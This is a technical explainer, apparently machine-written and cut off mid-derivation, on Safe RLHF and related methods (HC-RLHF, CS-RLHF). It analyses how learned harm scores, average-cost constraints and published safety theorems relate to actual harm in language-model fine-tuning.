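# Safety constraints measured by a learned harm score: what Safe RLHF guarantees

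## What does Safe RLHF constrain?

Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harmfulness of its responses under a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced it in *Safe RLHF* (2023). The method combines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants on people's preferences, with constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping a second quantity under a limit. When developers combine helpfulness and harmlessness into a single score, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Safe RLHF instead scores them separately and limits the harm score. Harm in text can't be measured directly, so this score comes from a neural network trained on human judgements of harmfulness.

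### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and annotators say which of two responses they prefer. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response to a prompt a single score, with higher scores for responses people prefer. They usually relate scores to preferences through the Bradley–Terry model (1952), in which the probability that annotators prefer response a to response b is σ(S(a) − S(b)), where S is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so a response that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm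 samples new responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

### A budget of cost

The budget comes from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that goes back to Eitan Altman's work in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the constrained version by adding one or more cost functions c(s, a), which assign a cost to taking action a in state s. Each cost function has a threshold that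 a policy's expected total cost must not exceed. The policies that respect every threshold form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected reward.

In this definition, whoever poses the problem supplies the cost function, along with the states and the reward, and the theory takes it as given. Its physical meaning varies with the application. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives as examples a signal that marks unsafe states and a continuous function of the distance to a constraint boundary. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) defines a feasible policy as safe "w.r.t c", meaning with respect to the given cost function. So a theorem about CMDPs can be correct while the policies it certifies are dangerous, if c leaves out the danger. For a robot arm with a torque limit, a sensor can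 measure roughly the quantity that wrecks the motor, but for a chatbot, somebody has to build c from human opinion.

In this framework, a language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, and its action is the next token. Dai and colleagues assign zero cost to every token except the last, which carries the cost of the whole response. If we ignore discounting, a policy's expected total cost is then the average cost of its complete responses over the training prompts.

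### From annotators' verdicts to a cost score

To build the cost function, Dai and colleagues use the annotation scheme that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed for *BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions and answers. An annotator first checks a prompt and its response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. The pair receives the safety label "safe" only if the annotator finds no risk in any category. The label applies to the whole exchange, so an alarming question followed by a response that defuses it can still count as safe.

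Annotators then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user asks how to synthesize methamphetamine, and accurate step-by-step instructions would rank high for helpfulness but count as extremely harmful. If annotators had to give one overall preference, each would have to resolve that conflict privately, and they would do so differently. Ji and colleagues also require the harmlessness ranking to agree with the labels, so a response labeled harmless always ranks above one labeled harmful.

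From the harmlessness data Dai and colleagues train the cost model, a network that gives a prompt and response one number, the cost score C. They start from a 7-billion-parameter language model and replace its final layer with one that has a single output. Take a pair of responses in which annotators judged a more harmful than b, and write s = +1 for a response with a harmful label and s = −1 for one with a harmless label. The loss for that pair, which training averages over the dataset and pushes down, is

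−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a)·C(a)) − log σ(s(b)·C(b)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". It falls as the network scores a, the more harmful response, further above b, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. The remaining terms use the safety labels to push the scores of responses labelled harmful above zero and those of responses labelled harmless below it.

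Suppose a has a harmful label and a score of 2, and b has a harmless label and a score of −1. The ranking term contributes 0.05 to the loss and the label terms contribute 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the ranking term at 0.05, because the difference is still 3, but raises the total to 4.07, because b is now on the wrong side of zero. Without the label terms, both sets of scores would have the same loss, and zero would not mark the boundary between harmful and harmless.

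Dai and colleagues interpret the whole loss within the Bradley–Terry model. They posit a virtual response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a score of zero. Nobody has to write this response or know what it would look like. Labeling a real response harmful then counts as judging it more harmful than the borderline one, and labeling it harmless counts as judging it less harmful.

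Harm can act as a constraint only because its score has a zero point. In the ICLR conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed this by training a cost model on the harmlessness rankings alone. Its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that they could not find a workable limit, and it predicted safety labels correctly only 55.4 percent of the time. When they instead used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the combined loss. Their explanation is that rankings give the direction of improvement, while labels give the threshold.

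### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues start with the problem they would like to solve, which uses a reward model R and a cost model C. The policy should maximize the average reward subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x from the training distribution and every response y that the policy might give. A single response with a cost above zero violates this constraint.

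They then set it aside, on the ground that guaranteeing safety for all potential responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. The difficulty is easy to see. A language model ordinarily gives at least a sliver of probability to every string of tokens, so the condition would cover an astronomical number of responses that no training run will ever sample. Sampling is good at estimating averages, and so an average takes the place of the universal condition: the policy must satisfy

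J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's responses. Put differently, the average cost score must not exceed the threshold −d. The authors' conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), call this the "relaxed" problem and describe d as a parameter "to overshoot the constraint". A positive d demands an average some way below zero, and the published runs used thresholds of 0 and −3.

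*Safe RLHF* constrains the average harm score, so responses with low scores can offset harmful ones. Suppose the threshold is zero and the policy gives ten responses, six with a score of −4 and four with a score of 5. The mean is −0.4, so the policy passes, although the cost model scores four of the ten responses as harmful. All constraints on expectations allow this, including those in the CMDP framework that *Safe RLHF* uses. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that in reinforcement learning generally, a policy can satisfy such a constraint while particular states remain unsafe. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast expected-cost limits with instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a car and an obstacle. They add that these hard limits are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

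How much low scores offset high ones in practice depends on the run. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of Safe RLHF fine-tuning, against only a few with the method it proposes. The developers of that method had an interest in the comparison. They replace C with max(C, 0), so that a very low score no longer offsets a high one, and require the average of the result to be zero. That can only happen if practically no response scores above zero, which was the original aim. The cost model still decides which responses count against the limit, whether the limit applies to each response or to the mean.

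Later papers describe Safe RLHF's constraint the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes it as a limit on expected harmfulness "as measured by" the cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as a limit on the expected value of a cost function learned from harmfulness preferences.

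### How the multiplier enforces the limit

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximize one quantity, so the constraint has to become part of the objective. Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the problem into

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ·J_C,

where J_R is the average reward and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy violates the constraint, J_C is positive, and a growing λ can make the expression as bad as one likes. If the policy meets the constraint with room to spare, J_C is negative and the best choice of λ is zero. For any fixed λ, what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC, which is why Kushwaha and colleagues call λ the price of violating the constraint.

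Training alternates between adjusting the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. The rule for the price is

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·J_C,

with a small learning rate α. This is a step uphill on the term λ·J_C, taken in the logarithm of λ so that λ can never become negative. Dai and colleagues estimate J_C from a moving average of recent cost scores.

In an invented example, λ = 2, α = 0.04, the threshold is zero and, for simplicity, the moving average equals the mean of one batch of four responses. Their cost scores are 6, 3, 1 and −4, with a mean of 1.5. The update adds 0.04 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.12 to ln λ, which multiplies λ by e^0.12, raising it from 2 to about 2.25. The table compares this batch with two others, also invented, that have the same mean.

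| Batch | Cost scores | Labels annotators would give | Mean score | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores match labels | 6, 3, 1, −4 | 3 harmful, 1 harmless | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cost model misses a harmful response | 6, 3, 1, −4 | 4 harmful | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cost model raises false alarms | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4 harmless | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The multiplier λ rises by the same amount in each case because the formula uses only the batch's mean score. It can also fall when it should rise. If the scores were −5, −3, −1 and 1, the mean would be −2 and λ would fall to about 1.70, even if annotators would have called all four responses harmful.

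Individual scores do matter in the other half of the procedure, where the algorithm updates the policy. There it weights the reward part of the update by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost part by λ/(1 + λ), so a rise in λ from 2 to 2.25 raises the weight on cost from 0.67 to 0.69. The cost part makes a response less likely if it scored worse than expected and more likely if it scored better. It therefore tends to make the harmful response in the middle row of the table, which scored −4, more likely. Neither half consults an annotator. The safety labels were used earlier to train C, and they have no further influence until someone trains a new cost model.

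The adaptive multiplier on the harm score does seem useful. Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than Safe RLHF, with the language model GPT-4 as judge. This supports using the multiplier to balance two learned scores, but it doesn't show how accurately those scores measure helpfulness and harm.

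The Safe RLHF team ran the whole pipeline three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still drew harmful responses from the current policy. In each round, annotators judged new responses, and the team trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the policy again. The cost function was fixed within a round but changed between rounds. A policy that met the limit in the first round did so under the first cost model. Under the next model, the same responses might have an average cost above or below zero.

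### Two gaps between the score and harm

Ideally, Safe RLHF would constrain the true cost, C*, an unobserved function that measures each response's harm correctly. If the learned cost, C, equaled C*, any feasible policy would keep average harm within the limit. C can differ from C* because its scores don't match annotators' judgments, or because those judgments don't match the actual harm. Both errors can occur even when users send the same kind of prompts that were used in training.

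The cost score C can differ from the safety label because it is only a prediction of that label. The designers fit C to labels on a finite set of responses, then apply it to new responses that no annotator has read, written by a policy that changes during training. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* notes that learned reward and cost models predict correctly only within a range, and for that reason Dai and colleagues use human evaluation to choose which stage of a training run to keep. Anyone who can pay annotators can measure the gap by sampling responses from the finished policy, collecting labels and counting how often the sign of the score disagrees with them.

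Collecting more labels of the same kind would not measure the gap between a safety label and the actual harm a response does in the world. Ji and colleagues count an exchange as harmless if it does not "engender or promote any harmful consequences or risks" as their 14 categories define them, and the annotator has to infer those consequences from the text. An annotator who does not know the correct dose of a drug may pass a response that gets it wrong. A crude political insult can be labeled harmful even though its only reader is not bothered by it. A single label also covers categories as different as controversial politics and terrorism. Each label applies to one prompt and one response, so it can miss the danger when a user assembles something harmful over several turns from responses that each look innocent.

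Dai and colleagues admitted annotators who agreed with the research team's answer keys at least 90 percent of the time, and accepted batches of labels on a similar standard of agreement. These checks bring the labels closer to what the researchers mean by harmful. They provide no information about what anyone did after reading a response, and no later stage of the pipeline collects any.

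## What do the published guarantees prove?

Several papers prove theorems about the kind of constraint that Safe RLHF uses. The theorems differ in which policy they cover and how they handle chance, but all of them concern the average of a cost function that somebody supplies. The oldest results come from CMDP theory.

### Duality when the cost function is given

Safe RLHF replaces a constrained problem with a search over a policy and a multiplier λ ≥ 0. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of J_R − λ·J_C that any policy can reach. A feasible policy has J_C ≤ 0, so its reward J_R can't exceed D(λ). Every D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the best feasible reward. If the gap is zero, the constrained problem and its dual have the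 same optimal value.

For convex problems, the duality gap is zero under mild conditions. A CMDP is not convex in the policy, but Paternain and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that its gap is also zero for a general class of policies. The dual problem is always convex and has only one unknown per constraint, however large the space of policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than unconstrained reinforcement learning, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the right multipliers.

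The duality gap can be positive in some cases. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range. Text generation doesn't have this uncertainty, because the next state is the current text plus one more token.

A zero gap gives the value of the best feasible policy, but not the policy itself. In an invented case with one prompt and two possible responses, answering has reward 1 and cost 1, refusing has reward 0 and cost −1, and the average cost must not exceed zero. The best feasible policy answers half the time, for a reward of 0.5. At a given λ, answering is worth 1 − λ and refusing is worth λ, so D(λ) is the larger of the two. Its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 0.5, so the gap is zero. But for any λ below 0.5 the best policy always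 answers and exceeds the cost limit, and for any λ above 0.5 it always refuses and gets zero reward. An algorithm that alternates between finding the best policy and adjusting λ will switch between always answering and always refusing. Only the average of its policies over time settles near the policy that answers half the time.

Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods, the algorithms that alternate in this way, apply to an average of the iterates and not to the last one. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the constraint by a small margin to remove the violation that usually remains after finitely many steps. Its proof uses occupancy measures, which are easily averaged lists of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

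RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model smooths out the swings. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded, and that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. Under those assumptions, the best policy for a given λ multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp((R − λC)/β), up to normalization, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model in the example above answers half the time, the best policy answers with probability σ((1 − 2λ)/β). This probability passes smoothly through one half at λ = 0.5, so no averaging is needed. The same paper shows that when the optimal multiplier is positive, the optimal policy's average cost equals the limit exactly, which leaves no margin for errors in the cost model.

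The paper also has a finite-sample theorem, but it covers only the multiplier. With probability 1 − δ, the λ estimated from sampled responses lies within a stated distance of the optimal one. The theorem's constants are so large that its conditions require at least about nine million sampled responses per prompt, even when β is 1 and reward, cost and λ are all at most 1 in size. That is a worst-case figure, and in the paper's experiments a small calibration set was enough to choose a λ at which the average score met the limit.

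### What a neural policy leaves out

Dai and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy through gradient steps and discourages large changes in any single step. Even with a perfect cost model, this setup would not meet the theorems' assumptions.

The duality results assume that the best policy is found at each λ. PPO may not find it, because it takes a limited number of noisy steps from one starting point, and local improvements aren't guaranteed to lead to the best policy. A neural network also can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is approximately zero for sufficiently rich networks, but they warn that this doesn't mean the problem can always be solved. Finally, λ responds to a moving average of recent scores, so it lags behind changes in the policy.

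Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Lagrangian methods guarantee feasibility only on average, and that one can't average the parameters of a large model. One can average the weights, but the resulting network won't necessarily behave like the average of the original networks. To get the theoretical guarantee, a developer could store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt, but Dai and colleagues kept a single checkpoint.

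These shortfalls can matter in practice. The developers of a later method ran Safe RLHF once at each of five limits, and it failed to meet the two strictest, as measured by the cost model itself.

### The average score and the average error

Suppose that training worked perfectly and the average score is within the limit. For every response, C* = C + (C* − C). Averages add, so

E[C*] = E[C] + E[C* − C],

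where each expectation runs over the prompts and over the trained policy's own responses. The average true cost is the average score plus the average error. The identity needs C* to be on the same scale as C, with the same zero, and assumes nothing else.

A constraint theorem bounds E[C], the average score. It does not bound E[C* − C], the average difference between the true cost and the score, because C* appears nowhere in its assumptions or proof. This omission doesn't matter in CMDP theory, where the given cost is the true cost.

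The table shows a hypothetical policy with a cost limit of zero. The policy's responses fall into three groups, and the cost model is wrong about only one of them.

| Type of response | Share | Cost score C | True cost C* | Error C* − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Harmful, recognized by the cost model | 10% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful, missed by the cost model | 30% | −2 | 6 | 8 |
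| Average | | −2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The average score is two points below the limit, while the average true cost is above it. Better optimization wouldn't help, and an optimizer that used the two points of slack to gain more reward would probably raise the true cost further.

The error term depends on the policy as well as on the cost model. If the model before training gave the missed type of response only 5 percent of the time, the cost model's average error on its responses would have been 0.4. Someone who measured the error on those responses could reasonably conclude that a limit of −0.5 left enough room. For the trained policy the error is six times as large, although the cost model hasn't changed.

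If the average error under the trained policy is at most b, then keeping the average score at or below −b keeps the average true cost at or below zero. A theorem about the true cost C* needs either a bound like this or some direct information about C*. Neither of the two best-known guarantees for Safe RLHF provides such a bound.

### HC-RLHF tests the finished policy

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, avoids the convergence problems by testing the policy after training. It follows the Seldonian framework, in which a user chooses a safety function g and a tolerated failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return either a solution with g ≤ 0 or "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

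HC-RLHF uses the safety function

g = E[C] − τ,

where C is the trained cost model and τ is the limit. So a policy is "safe" in the theorem when its average cost score is at most τ.

The algorithm begins by splitting the prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains a candidate policy under a pessimistic constraint: the average score plus a multiple of the scores' standard deviation must stay within the limit. The multiple grows when batches are small, when the test set is small, or when the user asks for more confidence. The candidate then responds to the m test prompts and the cost model scores the responses. From these scores the algorithm computes

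U = mean + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If U ≤ 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

When the limit is zero, g is the average score. The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if the policy's average score is above zero and U is at or below zero. U would then be below the average it is meant to bound from above. Student's t-test bounds the probability of this by δ, so the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ.

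The proof would hold for a policy from any source, provided that training never used the test prompts. It doesn't rely on duality, convergence or averages over iterates, and the pessimistic constraint only makes the candidate more likely to pass. The HC-RLHF theorem therefore covers the network that a developer would actually deploy. This is a real advantage over the CMDP theorems, which describe ideal policies.

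The proof assumes that the mean of the test scores follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for thousands of prompts unless a few extreme scores dominate. The developers also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the scores lie in a known range but gives a wider safety margin. For the policy in the table, with 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test adds about 0.04 to the mean. Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.68 if the scores could lie anywhere between −20 and 20.

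The algorithm as printed also contains a mistake: it compares the upper bound on C with zero, when it should compare the upper bound on C − τ with zero. The two tests are the same when τ = 0, but at τ = −4 a policy with an average score of −1 could pass even though it is three points over the limit. Subtracting τ from each score fixes this.

The probability 1 − δ applies to runs of the whole procedure, not to the policies it returns. Suppose a training method always produces candidates slightly over the limit, and the test passes one in ten of them. The algorithm then returns an unsafe policy in 10 percent of runs, as the theorem allows at δ = 0.1, yet every policy it returns is unsafe. The stated guarantee also no longer holds if a developer keeps retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a policy passes.

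None of this accounts for the average error. For the policy in the table, if the sample mean is exactly −2, U is −1.87 with 400 test prompts, −1.96 with 4,000 and −2.00 with 400,000. More prompts improve the estimate of the average score, but the average true cost stays at 0.4. The test would pass this policy at all three sizes, with increasing confidence.

HC-RLHF's cost model is weaker than Safe RLHF's in one respect. HC-RLHF trains it on harmlessness rankings alone, without the label terms that fix the zero point, so an arbitrary shift in the scores could decide whether a policy passes.

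To check the theorem, the developers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, each time drawing 1,000 training prompts by resampling. They evaluated each result on a large held-out dataset and found no failures. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would show no failures only about 4 percent of the time, so the result supports the claim, although resampled trials are not fully independent. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad policy. A failure was defined as an average cost score above zero, so a policy like the one in the table would have counted as a success in all 30 trials. The developers used the same cost model to train each policy, test it, and check whether the pass was correct.

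The developers did use an outside judge for a different comparison. A GPT-4-class model compared responses to 100 prompts from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, both starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF 46 times and Safe RLHF 29 times, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that lower scores went along with less harmful text, but a preference between two policies can't show that either one meets a limit.

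### CS-RLHF fixes the penalty

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), which Pandit and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, drops the adaptive multiplier. The policy maximizes

J_R − λ·max(E[c] − d, 0),

where λ is now a fixed number, d is the limit, and c is a new cost model that gives each response a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning unsafe. While the average score is within the limit, the penalty is zero, and pushing the average lower earns nothing.

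In the example with one prompt and two responses, this change stops the swinging. For any fixed λ above 0.5, the single best policy is to answer half the time. Answering more often incurs a penalty larger than the added reward, and answering less often loses reward with no benefit.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 compares π̂, the best policy for the penalized objective, with π*, the best policy for the original constrained problem. It states that if all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, then π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, and that π̂ exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε.

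One can derive both parts from a single inequality. Write V for the amount by which π̂ exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. Since π* meets the limit and pays no penalty, and since no policy does better than π̂ on the penalized objective,

J_R(π̂) − λV ≥ J_R(π*).

Rearranging the inequality gives λV ≤ J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*). Neither λ nor V is negative, so J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*), which is the claim about reward. Average rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, so the difference is at most 2R_max and V ≤ 2R_max/λ. For this bound to keep the violation within ε, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε, which is twice the published constant.

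The published proof gets the smaller constant by treating the penalized value of π* as at least zero. That holds if π*'s average reward is not negative, but the theorem assumes only that rewards are bounded in size. Learned rewards are often negative because a Bradley–Terry model does not fix the zero point of its rewards.

A small example shows the difference. Let R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, so that the published condition allows λ = 10. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses. The first has reward 1 and a cost 0.15 above the limit, and the second has reward −1 and a cost exactly at the limit. The only feasible policy always gives the second response, and its penalized value is −1. Always giving the first response has a higher penalized value, 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5. The best penalized policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than the theorem's bound of 0.1. At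 λ = 20, the value of always giving the first response falls to −2, so the feasible policy is better.

The mistake is easy to repair and leaves the idea of the theorem intact. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the published constant is correct. The size of the constant matters more when one compares the theorem with the training runs. Pandit and colleagues set λ to 20 and clip scores at 50. If rewards really ranged from −50 to 50, the corrected bound would allow an overshoot of 5 on a cost that can't exceed 1. Even if they stayed between −5 and 5, the bound would allow an overshoot of 0.5. Added to a limit of 0.5, that permits an average cost of 1, which every possible policy satisfies. (The paper lists its thresholds as −0.4 and −0.5. For a cost between 0 and 1 these make sense only with the sign convention of Safe RLHF, where the limit is −d.)

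The paper acknowledges that it uses a moderate λ and does not use R_max, and it defends this choice with experiments. At λ = 30, all the tested responses scored as safe, but many lost a good deal of reward. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 0.05 with rewards between −5 and 5 would require λ = 200. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for the published runs, even on the learned cost.

It also assumes that π̂ is exactly optimal, which PPO doesn't guarantee. HC-RLHF's held-out test could fill this gap, since it would work equally well on a policy trained with a fixed penalty.

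"Certifiable" refers to a fairly narrow claim, that with a large enough λ, an ideal optimizer would find a policy whose average learned cost is within ε of the limit. Pandit and colleagues note that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. Their evidence about human judgements is separate from the theorem. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, human evaluators judged 17 responses from CS-RLHF unsafe, compared with 86 from Safe RLHF, which is a large improvement.

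The same paper includes an experiment relevant to the split between average score and average error. It trained policies with each combination of old or new cost model and old or new objective, and human evaluators then judged the policies' responses to prompts from the paper's own collection.

| Cost model | Training objective | Responses judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% |
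| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% |

Changing only the objective, which is the part the theorem addresses, raised the share of safe responses by about 6 percentage points. Changing only the cost model raised it by about 11 points, and changing both raised it by nearly 30. This evidence is imperfect because changing the cost model also changes the scale and threshold, and because the developers had a stake in the outcome. Still, the results suggest that enforcing the limit well improves safety most when the score measures harm well.

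### What a conditional guarantee is good for

These theorems take the cost model as given, but they still help narrow down why a policy is harmful. A policy trained with plain Safe RLHF might be harmful because training never met the limit, because a small sample of scores looked better than the true average, or because the cost model is wrong. HC-RLHF's test limits how often a policy with either of the first two problems passes. If a policy passes and still does harm, the first things to check are the cost model and the decision to constrain only an average.

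The HC-RLHF proof assumes almost nothing about C except that the test scores are independent and their mean is roughly normal. A developer could therefore use a more accurate cost model in the same test, and the same proof would apply.

The papers state some of the conditions. The HC-RLHF paper explicitly defines its safety function in terms of the cost model, and warns that the guarantee can degrade if prompts in deployment differ from those in training. Pandit and colleagues list their small training set of 2,500 examples as a limitation, and note that policy training is often highly sensitive to noise in the reward and cost estimates. The abstracts are worded less carefully. The HC-RLHF abstract says the method is proven to rarely return an "unsafe solution", and readers learn only from the definition of g that this means a policy whose average score is too high.

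Pandit and colleagues come closest to the missing error term in an appendix about choosing the best of several sampled responses. There they assume a bound, for each prompt, on the cost model's mean squared error over responses from a reference model. Theorem 4.1 does not use this assumption. If the reference is the model before training, the bound also becomes less informative as training moves the policy further from that model, because rare responses on which the cost model is badly wrong can become common.

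## What does the threshold mean?

The theorems hold for any cost function and any limit, so they give no reason to prefer a limit of 0 to one of −3, or to call either strict. Interpreting a limit requires knowing what a score of zero means, what a one-point difference means, and which mixtures of responses can produce a given average.

### The labels fix the zero point

Dai and colleagues train the cost model on rankings and safety labels together. Take the label terms of the loss first, and a response that annotators would label harmful with probability p. Its expected contribution to the loss is

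−p·log σ(C) − (1 − p)·log σ(−C).

The derivative is zero where σ(C) = p, so the best score is the log-odds of a harmful label, C = log(p/(1 − p)). A score of zero means the response has a 50 percent chance of being labeled harmful. A score of −3 means a 4.7 percent chance, and a score of 3 means a 95.3 percent chance. This agrees with imagining a borderline response that scores zero, because σ(C) is also the probability that a real response is judged more harmful than the borderline one. The borderline score is zero for every prompt, so scores can be compared between a question about cake and a question about explosives.

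Rankings also shape the scores. If annotators' rankings and labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with a single set of scores, every term in the loss would be lowest at those scores, and the log-odds interpretation would be exact. Real judgements may not fit a single set of scores. Suppose two responses each have a 1 percent chance of a harmful label, but annotators rank the slightly less tactful one as more harmful 95 percent of the time. The labels alone would give both responses a score of −4.6, while the rankings alone would put them 2.9 points apart. The full loss is lowest at about −4.0 for the less tactful response and −6.7 for the other, which correspond to chances of 1.9 and 0.1 percent.

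Both individual predictions are now wrong, but they still average 1 percent. The rankings push the two scores apart, and adding the same amount to both leaves the ranking term unchanged. The pair's position on the scale therefore depends only on the labels, and the best position is where the average predicted chance equals the actual share of harmful labels.

### Can rankings overrule the labels?

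Pandit and colleagues argue, using an example they construct in an appendix, that the loss can give a positive, and therefore "unsafe", score to a response that annotators have labeled safe. If this were right, zero would not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses even in Safe RLHF.

Their example has two harmless responses. They fix the score of the safer one, A, at −0.9. Annotators always rank the other, B, as more harmful than A, which pushes B's score up, while B's own label pushes it down. For K responses Pandit and colleagues count K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels. Writing N for the number of comparisons, B's best score satisfies

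K·σ(B) = N·σ(A − B).

The ranking side grows with K because there are (K − 1)/2 comparisons per label. At K = 5, there are two comparisons per label, and B's best score is about 0.12. The algebra is correct for the loss as written.

But the loss that Dai and colleagues print has a different count. It averages over pairs, and each pair brings one ranking term and a label term for each of its two responses. If B appears in N comparisons, its label appears N times as well. The condition becomes

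N·σ(B) = N·σ(A − B),

so B = A/2 = −0.45, whatever N is. The table gives B's best score under both versions for the numbers of responses per prompt that Dai and colleagues collected, which ranged from three to six.

| Responses per prompt | Comparisons per label in the example | B's score, each label counted once per response | B's score, labels repeated in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
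| 4 | 1.5 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.31 | −0.45 |

More generally, the printed loss keeps the scores of harmless responses from rising above zero. This holds for K responses to one prompt when annotators agree on the labels and every harmful response is ranked as more harmful than every harmless one, as the annotation rules require. If the highest-scoring harmless response had a score C above zero, its label would push the score down in each of its K − 1 pairs with a force of σ(C), which is more than one half. Rankings would push the score up only in pairs with less harmful responses. Those responses are also labeled harmless, so they score no higher, and the upward force in each such pair is at most one half. The net force is therefore downward, so scores that put a harmless response above zero can't minimize the loss.

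Even with each label counted once, B's positive score depends on holding A's score at −0.9. B's best score is above zero only while A's is above −ln(K − 2), which is about −1.1 for five responses. The loss doesn't keep A's score there, since A's harmless label and its place in the ranking both push it lower. Pandit and colleagues assume that A's score is already perfect.

A second example in the same paper pairs a harmless response scored −0.92 with a harmful one scored 2.61. Pandit and colleagues report a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 for this correctly scored pair and conclude that training would drive the model away from a good answer. Dai and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 0.44. The example puts the harmless response in the position meant for the more harmful one, which reverses the ranking term. This explains only part of the discrepancy, because the formula gives 3.96 even with the term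 reversed.

So the objection fails against the loss as published, though it would apply to a developer who removed duplicate labels before training and kept all the pairs. It also assumes that each score can be set independently, but a neural network has to fit many responses with one set of weights. The network can give a harmless response a positive score by mistake, but such mistakes are prediction errors and don't come from the number of comparisons.

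### Scores without a zero

If the label terms are removed, the zero point goes with them. Let b(x) be any function of the prompt, and add it to every score for that prompt, so that C′(y, x) = C(y, x) + b(x). Then for any two responses y and z to the same prompt,

C′(y, x) − C′(z, x) = C(y, x) − C(z, x), so the ranking loss is unchanged, and

E[C′] = E[C] + E[b(x)], so the average score is not.

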